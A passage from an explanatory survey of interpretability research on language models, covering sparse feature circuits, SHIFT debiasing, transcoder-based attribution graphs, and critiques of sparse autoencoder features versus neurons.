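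Gemma's circuit, with 223 nodes, was similar but also had features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural. In both models, the circuit shared over 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases, so the models seem to handle the two constructions in much the same way.

However, both hand-labelled circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. This seems low for 86 nodes, since fewer than 100 account for most of Pythia's performance on average across four kinds of sentence. But this kind of sentence may be harder than the others, and the count of fewer than 100 may leave out early-layer nodes, which the 86 include. The two routes only partly explain the model's performance. The rest might come from weaker features that do the same things, or from a different mechanism.

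Later work has applied the approach to larger models and other behaviours. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko et al., 2025) adapted it to Gemma-1 2B to study how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The study found features that detect when the prompt has shown a completed task, and traced causal links from these to features that carry out the task. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from 2025, places SAEs only in the residual stream and only at some layers, which avoids training one for every layer. It also selects features by optimising a mask over all of them, and reports that this works much better than thresholding estimated effects.

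### Removing gender from a classifier

If features are easier to interpret than neurons, people should be able to use them to correct a model. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They find the circuit behind a classifier's decisions, have a person inspect every feature in it, and ablate the ones the person judges irrelevant to the task. They can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

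Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using Pythia's activations, averaged over each person's biography. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier had mostly learned to classify gender, since its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of the test cases and their profession in 61.9%.

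Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in this classifier's circuit irrelevant and set them to zero. One of the removed features was active on words related to women in biographies of women, and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that was active on words like "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). For Gemma, they removed 43 of 46 features.

The table shows the results on the test data, in per cent. Gender accuracy should be close to 50, the level of chance. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups (male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses).

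| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
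| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with test-type labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with test-type labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

In Pythia, SHIFT raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0% without retraining. Removing the same number of random features did nothing, so the improvement depended on the human judgements. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although the retraining used only the original biographies, in which gender predicted profession perfectly.

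Two of the comparison methods had an unfair advantage over SHIFT, because they used balanced data with gender labels to select the features or neurons that contributed most to recognising gender. In Pythia, the features chosen by people still did as well as those selected automatically, and better for the worst group. Neurons selected automatically did much worse. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the neurons that contributed most to recognising gender also helped to recognise the profession. They had planned to try SHIFT with neurons chosen by people, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

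The concept bottleneck is a stronger baseline. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those similarities. The researcher has to name the concepts that should matter, whereas SHIFT requires someone to recognise those that shouldn't. In Gemma, the bottleneck's accuracy on the worst group was 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT before retraining. SHIFT was more accurate only after retraining. Marks and colleagues chose the layer of Gemma where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement, so the gains there may be unusually large.

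The person judging the features must understand the intended task, recognise from the example texts that a feature is about gender, and decide that gender should play no part. This is easier than guessing the problem in advance, and it doesn't require biographies that separate gender from profession. But Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, after constructing the training data so that gender would be the problem. Their experiment shows that people can recognise gender features when they see them. It is weaker evidence that someone with no idea what was wrong would have noticed.

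### Was the gender problem too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT. Of the 55 features removed from Pythia, 10 came from the SAE for the embeddings, which represent individual tokens before any layer has processed them. Removing only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Removing features that can do little more than recognise words like "she" was therefore enough to get most of the benefit.

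The problem doesn't require an SAE. The reply describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new classifier on activations from an early layer of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The same approach reached only 86.5% with activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

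Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and SHIFT was designed for cases where nobody knows what the problem is. The reply is therefore a better objection to using SAEs to remove gender than to using them to discover it. But when the signal is in individual words, there are simpler ways to discover it too. A researcher could list the words that most affect the classifier and would probably find "she" near the top. The reply calls for harder tests of SHIFT and doesn't conclude that the method is bad. One such test is separating what a person wants from what merely looks good to that person, where no list of words would be enough.

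### Finding the behaviours automatically

In the work on grammar and on biographies, the researchers chose which behaviour to explain. Marks and colleagues also automated that choice, using Pythia-70M and a large collection of text. They began with places where the model gave the correct next token a probability above roughly 90% in some experiments and 74% in others. They left out cases where the last token of the context and the answer had appeared together earlier in the text, since the model could have copied the answer.

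Next, they described each remaining case by a vector taken from inside the model. They tried several kinds, including activations, SAE features, estimated indirect effects, and the gradients that training would use to adjust the model's weights. A clustering algorithm then grouped cases with similar vectors, on the idea that similar vectors indicate similar mechanisms. The largest runs clustered 100,000 cases. Finally, they found a feature circuit for each cluster by estimating the effect of setting each node to zero. The pipeline produced thousands of clusters and circuits without anyone specifying a behaviour.

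One cluster contained sequences that count upwards, such as numbered steps in instructions. Its circuit combined two kinds of feature, although the cluster looked like a single behaviour. Some features handle succession for many numbers and letters. Others respond to a specific repeated pattern, such as a "3" that followed the same word earlier in the text. Together, they let the model predict "Chapter 4" after it has seen "Chapter 3".

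Another cluster contained predictions of the word "to" before a verb. Its circuit had two largely separate mechanisms. One promoted "to" directly after words that can take it, as in "They were excited to", and the other promoted it after the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". A researcher who started with a single hypothesis about when the model predicts "to" could easily have missed one of them.

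The features for succession and repetition match mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in attention heads using hand-made data. This is some evidence that the pipeline finds real mechanisms, but not that it finds new ones. Marks and colleagues say that evaluating the clusters and circuits is an important open problem. The search is automatic, but somebody still has to read the features to learn what a circuit does, and most of the thousands of published circuits have no labels.

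## Feature graphs that explain single outputs

Marks and colleagues used many prompts to build circuits that describe how a model performs a task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out to explain a single output on a single prompt, and in larger models. Their method, which extends work by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, produces an attribution graph. The graph shows the features active on the prompt, with estimates of how much each one influences the others and the output. Researchers do not need a hypothesis about the mechanism or a counterfactual prompt, but they must first train a large second network.

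### Transcoders

An SAE only reconstructs activations at one point in the network, so its features describe what the network represents there but not how it computes the activations at the next point. Thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function, lie between the SAE features before an MLP and those after it. Suppose an MLP computes $\max(u + w - 1, 0)$, where $u$ and $w$ are the activations of two features before it. Raising $u$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if $w$ is 1, but has no effect if $w$ is 0. The influence of $u$ on anything after the MLP therefore depends on the input, and a gradient measures it only near the current input.

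A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features from a large dictionary. In the example, it could learn a single feature that adds $u$ and $w$, subtracts 1, and passes the total on if it is positive. The contribution of $u$ to that total is $u$, whatever $w$ is. The nonlinear step now happens inside a feature that a person can inspect.

Suppose an earlier feature $s$ writes to the residual stream in direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ reads from it along direction $e_t$. Each unit of $s$'s activation then adds $d_s \cdot e_t$ to the total that determines whether $t$ is active. This connection weight depends only on the transcoder's parameters, so it is the same on every prompt. But many large connection weights have no effect in practice because they link features that never seem to be active together. This is one reason Ameisen and colleagues mostly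 study one prompt at a time.

They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a_\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}_\ell$ are

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_\ell x_\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{\text{dec}}_{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

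As with an SAE, training penalises errors and active features, here with the errors added up over every layer's MLP output.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because networks often strengthen the same signal across several layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to features in the first layer. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

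The per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph's shorter path is inaccurate.

### Building a graph for one prompt

The first step is to replace every MLP in the model with the transcoder's prediction. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The model with this replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

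The replacement model changes the answer half the time, so it can't explain every answer, and the researchers correct it for the prompt under study. They run the original model on that prompt and record its activations. They then add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the real output minus the prediction, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original activations and output exactly. The error terms would also make up for a poor transcoder, so this match is no evidence that the features are good.

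With those values frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through attention heads.

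Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 at an earlier token. A head gives that token an attention weight of 0.4, and with an attention weight of 1 it would add 1.5 to $t$ for every unit of $s$. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has a weight of 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If an error term adds 0.7 and another feature subtracts 0.3, the total reaching $t$ is 1.6. This is above $t$'s threshold of 1, so $t$ has an activation of 1.6. The incoming edges therefore fully account for $t$'s activation on this prompt, though some of them may come from error terms that nobody can interpret.

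An edge measures a feature's effect relative to an activation of zero, whereas activation patching usually uses the feature's activation on another prompt as the baseline. As a result, building a graph requires no counterfactual prompt, but a graph for an addition problem contains many features that represent only that the text is about numbers. A well-chosen pair of prompts would cancel these features out.

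Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose the output gets 0.4 of its input from $s$ and 0.6 from $t$, and $t$ gets half of its input from $s$ and half from an error term. The influence of $s$ on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the error term's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature with high influence may either support or oppose the output.

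Finally, a person groups similar features into supernodes. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different forms and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

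Grouping features is necessary because individual ones are often too specific. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. But grouping brings back some of the human judgement that unsupervised training was meant to avoid.

### Checking the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues change the activation of a group of features, calculate how this would change the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and hold those outputs at the calculated values in the original model. The later layers then run normally, except that the attention weights stay frozen.

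Some of these checks are almost certain to succeed because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same linear weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. Effects further along a path, and especially on the model's output, are more informative.

The researchers also had considerable freedom in choosing the intervention. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they used negative multiples of the original activations. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They suspect that strong interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. These experiments therefore show that a feature can influence the output in the predicted direction, but they don't reliably measure how much it did so in the original run.

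In a broader test that depended less on such choices, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results support short steps in a graph reasonably well, but long chains much less.

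### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

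The graph contained two routes from the Dallas features to "Austin". In the longer one, the Dallas features activated features for Texas. These promoted "Austin" together with features that promote the name of a capital. The other route consisted of direct edges from the Dallas features to "Austin".

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. This suggests that the model handles the two parts of the question separately before combining them.

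In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the features for one state with those for another. They made a second graph for the same question about Oakland, where the intermediate features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

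This swap resembles an interchange intervention on an algorithm that finds the state and then looks up its capital. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until swaps give the right answers, but the transcoder learned its features without being trained on this task, so there was less opportunity to fit them to the test. The swap is good evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut.

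*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a similar result with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so finding this step may not require a transcoder.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise because it writes one token at a time. They thought features for the rhyme and for the meaning of the line would combine to select "rabbit" only at the end. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat he would have guessed beforehand that the model thinks ahead in various contexts.

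The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". These promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line, several words later.

A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

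A further experiment tested whether position mattered by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at one token at a time, while activating a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word only at the line break. The result fits an explanation in which the model selects a word there and retrieves it at later tokens.

In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In another example, activating "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

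Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. The experiments are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a future word and writes towards it, but they don't establish how often.

### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

The researchers chose both cases from among their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs revealed only a small part of the mechanism.

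Attention causes some of the failures. A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head moved it, because the researchers freeze the attention weights. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but it omits the main step, in which an induction head attends to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Path patching can find such a step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backward in this case.

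The problem also affects questions that have no such familiar mechanism. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose this option because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". Finding features that marked the correct option took further manual work.

To extend the graphs to attention, researchers could attribute each attention weight to pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. With 100 active features at each position, a single head would have 10,000 pairs. The relevant information may also be spread across several heads. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers as well as for MLPs. The neuron-based method from 2026 avoids training a transcoder, but it also freezes attention weights, so it doesn't explain them either.

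Error terms can hide the mechanism too. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled capitals and letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The transcoder should do better on more ordinary prompts, such as ones about optical fibres or patent examiners, because its training data included many similar texts. Even so, in one example from the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens, and the rest started at error terms. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% came from the input tokens.

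A third type of failure comes from inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are inactive, and the graph shows only active features. To find the inactive features, Lindsey and colleagues had to compare such a question with a counterfactual prompt about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

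### Graphs for open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they cannot repeat these experiments on it. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made the method available for models with public weights. The software builds a graph from existing transcoders, displays it and lets users intervene on its features. Anthropic announced the release with graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them.

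Training a transcoder still takes considerable computing time if nobody has trained one for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They add that the same graphs can use per-layer transcoders, or even neurons.

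### When an intervention changes which features are active

A graph contains the features that were active in the original run, but an intervention can make other features active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how much this matters in pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers. Most of the tests used TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the $K$ highest.

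Suppose $K$ is 1 and two features have scores of 1.00 and 0.95, so their activations are 1.00 and 0. If an intervention lowers the first score by 0.10, the graph predicts activations of 0.90 and 0. The actual activations are 0 and 0.95, because the second feature now has the higher score.

In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change, measured by squared size.

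Li proposed a "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features and then selects the top $K$ again. It gives the correct answer in the example above. The table compares the margin graph with the standard graph. The first three rows give the median error relative to the size of the true change, and the last row gives the average error in logits.

| What the graph predicts | Standard graph | Margin graph | Predicting no change |
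|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations, Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 1 |
| Feature activations, Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Feature activations, Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 1 |
| Preference for the correct verb, Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.237 |

The margin graph predicted the features in TopK SAEs much better than the standard graph did. The standard graph was already fairly accurate for the ReLU pair, where a feature's activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping.

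In the last row, however, the margin graph did worse than predicting no change. To test the output, Li put each graph's predicted features into the model but kept the old error term. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction can change sharply even though the model's real activation barely changes. In the original model, the error term shifts in the opposite direction and cancels most of that change. The old error term doesn't cancel it, so predicting the features more accurately made the output prediction worse.

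These results mainly affect claims about what other features would do after an intervention. A standard graph does not reliably predict which features in a TopK SAE will become active or inactive. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer. In Li's timing test of 48 interventions on an A100 processor, it was also faster, taking 2.93 milliseconds compared with 10.3 for building the margin graph.

The results also affect comparisons between graphs from different SAEs, because two SAEs may have learned much the same thing even when a feature in one graph has no counterpart in the other. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's. The reconstruction scored 0.85 out of 1 when the second graph kept all its features, but 0.47 when it kept only the active ones. Most of the drop came from features just below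 the cutoff.

The problem doesn't affect a graph's account of how active features add up on the original prompt, since no features change there. It also doesn't affect the result of the swap from Texas to California, because Lindsey and colleagues ran the original model and observed its answer. How far Li's numbers apply to cross-layer transcoders is less clear. The transcoders' JumpReLU activations also jump at a threshold, but unlike TopK SAEs, they don't fix the number of active features. Li's main experiments cover TopK and ReLU SAEs in models with at most 160 million parameters, so the size of the problem in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku is unknown.

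## The case that learned features are the wrong unit

Training a dictionary takes computing time and adds a second network that can introduce errors, so its features need to be better than the original network's own units. Sceptics argue that researchers judged neurons by an unfair test and that learned features have serious defects of their own.

### The neurons inside an MLP

Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject-verb agreement, but the "neurons" they took from an MLP were coordinates of its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B using the neurons themselves. Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates.

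The neurons' axes matter because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and two neurons receive 1 and −1. Their activations are 1 and 0. If the pair were first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs would be 1.41 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back would give 1 and −1. Rotation therefore changes what the layer computes, so training can favor aligning concepts with single neurons. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

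The MLP's output has no privileged basis because it is added to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. A single active neuron usually writes to nearly every output coordinate, so a circuit that can be described with one neuron may take thousands of output coordinates to describe.

The experiment used the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues. For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to estimate every unit's effect, kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They measured faithfulness and completeness, which is the share of performance that remains when they ablate only the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

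Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates in both Llama and Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues found a gap of roughly that size between features and their version of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, so much of the features' advantage may have come from the choice of coordinates.

### Closing the remaining gap with RelP

SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers scored both with integrated gradients, but the gap closed when they switched to RelP (relevance patching). Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified version of the network.

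| Step in the network | What it does | Rule in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides an activation by a measure of its size | Keep the divisor at its value in this run |
| Attention | Takes a weighted average over tokens | Keep the weights at their values in this run |
| SiLU, the MLP's nonlinear function | Multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number | Keep the factor at its value in this run |
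| Gating in the MLP | Multiplies two numbers that both depend on the MLP's input | Halve the gradient |

The last rule halves the gradient to prevent double counting. Suppose a neuron squares its input, so an input of 3 gives 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives a credit of 18, twice the neuron's output. Halving the gradient gives a credit of 9. Without this rule, the credit would double each time a path passed through an MLP.

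The simplified network gives the same output as the original on the prompt under study, and the researchers test the circuits in the original network. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in these experiments.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features even though the SAE circuits could include error terms. Neurons also did well when the researchers had no counterfactual prompts and measured effects relative to zero. The attention heads ran normally throughout these tests, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' contribution to the behaviour.

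### Small circuits of neurons can still be hard to read

The researchers also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a transcoder. The search selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, naming a capital, and "Austin".

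They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for states could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its supposed role. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in layer 23 flipped the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

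These interventions show that a few neurons can carry a step of reasoning, but not that neurons are generally interpretable. The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense. They also manually removed 12 neurons from every circuit because these were always active and seemed to carry no task-specific information.

Some of the other neurons remain polysemantic. One that matters for agreement has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural forms in other languages. Its automatic description mentions the names of scholars.

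Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. When Llama adds two numbers, one neuron in layer 28 contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents. The researchers found its role by labelling every sum with its last digit and looking for neurons whose estimated effects followed the labels. They had to choose the property before searching for it, which researchers who train dictionaries hope to avoid.

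A defender of SAEs can accept all the results on circuit size and still prefer features because they are easier to read. The comparison on subject-verb agreement measured size and performance, not readability. The researchers concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also tested connections, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Their more modest recommendation, to compare any new dictionary method with MLP neurons, is hard to dispute.

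### A good reconstruction can have the wrong features

Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no error term. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. With about 160 features active per token, an SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations and left the other 15% in the error term.

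Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error would not guarantee that it has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Some directions were active far more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks. Four SAE architectures each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of which were among the most frequently active.

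The fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally frequent, it recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. This supports the reply that better architectures can fix some of the defects. However, the researchers gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, which nobody knows for a real network. Real SAEs may still do better than these percentages suggest, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with one another more than 160 would in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream.

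### Features that split or disappear

A larger dictionary may have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, a related problem, a broad feature stops responding wherever a narrower one is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that is inactive on texts about algebra because an "algebra" feature responds instead. Training encourages absorption because one active feature is sparser than two.

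Absorption can mislead a causal experiment. If a researcher sets the "math" feature to zero on a text about algebra, nothing changes, because the feature was already zero. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that the text is about mathematics.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured splitting in features for the first letters of a word. The table shows the percentage of words with a given beginning on which each feature was active.

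| Number of features in the SAE | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Words starting with "a" | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | Words starting with "a" | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | Words starting with "ab" | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | Words starting with "ap" | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | Words starting with "as" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 78 |

In the larger SAE, the "a" feature misses most of the words that the narrower features detect. But Peng and colleagues found that detection of "a" words improved again in much larger SAEs. They had allowed 32 features to be active at once in the small SAEs and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in all of them, the loss disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. Researchers can relax this limit, but they then have more features to read for each activation.

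Peng and colleagues explain these results with a theory in which every representation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list. If the theory is right, a small SAE should learn the most common features on the list, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features did have a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

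This is the best reply to the claim that features are merely products of the dictionary's size. But Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They didn't test activations inside a chat model. A match between two directions also doesn't show what either one causes.

### Different features from different random seeds

SAEs can learn different features even when they differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained such SAEs with about 131,000 features on activations from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears to explain a behaviour in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another.

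Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should treat consistency as a goal when they design and evaluate SAEs. They pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. For TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations, this average was about 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that the SAEs share 80% of their features.

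The two papers' results also conflict on whether TopK SAEs make features more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK did much better on artificial data, where the average similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard design. But those data had only 16 features in 8 dimensions, and the researchers had set the TopK SAE's size and sparsity to the correct values. It is still unclear whether TopK is more consistent on real activations.

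In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to reappear from one training run to another. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the features from one run had a close match in another. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. These measurements are averages over ordinary text, though, and a feature with little effect on average could still be decisive for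 a rare behaviour.

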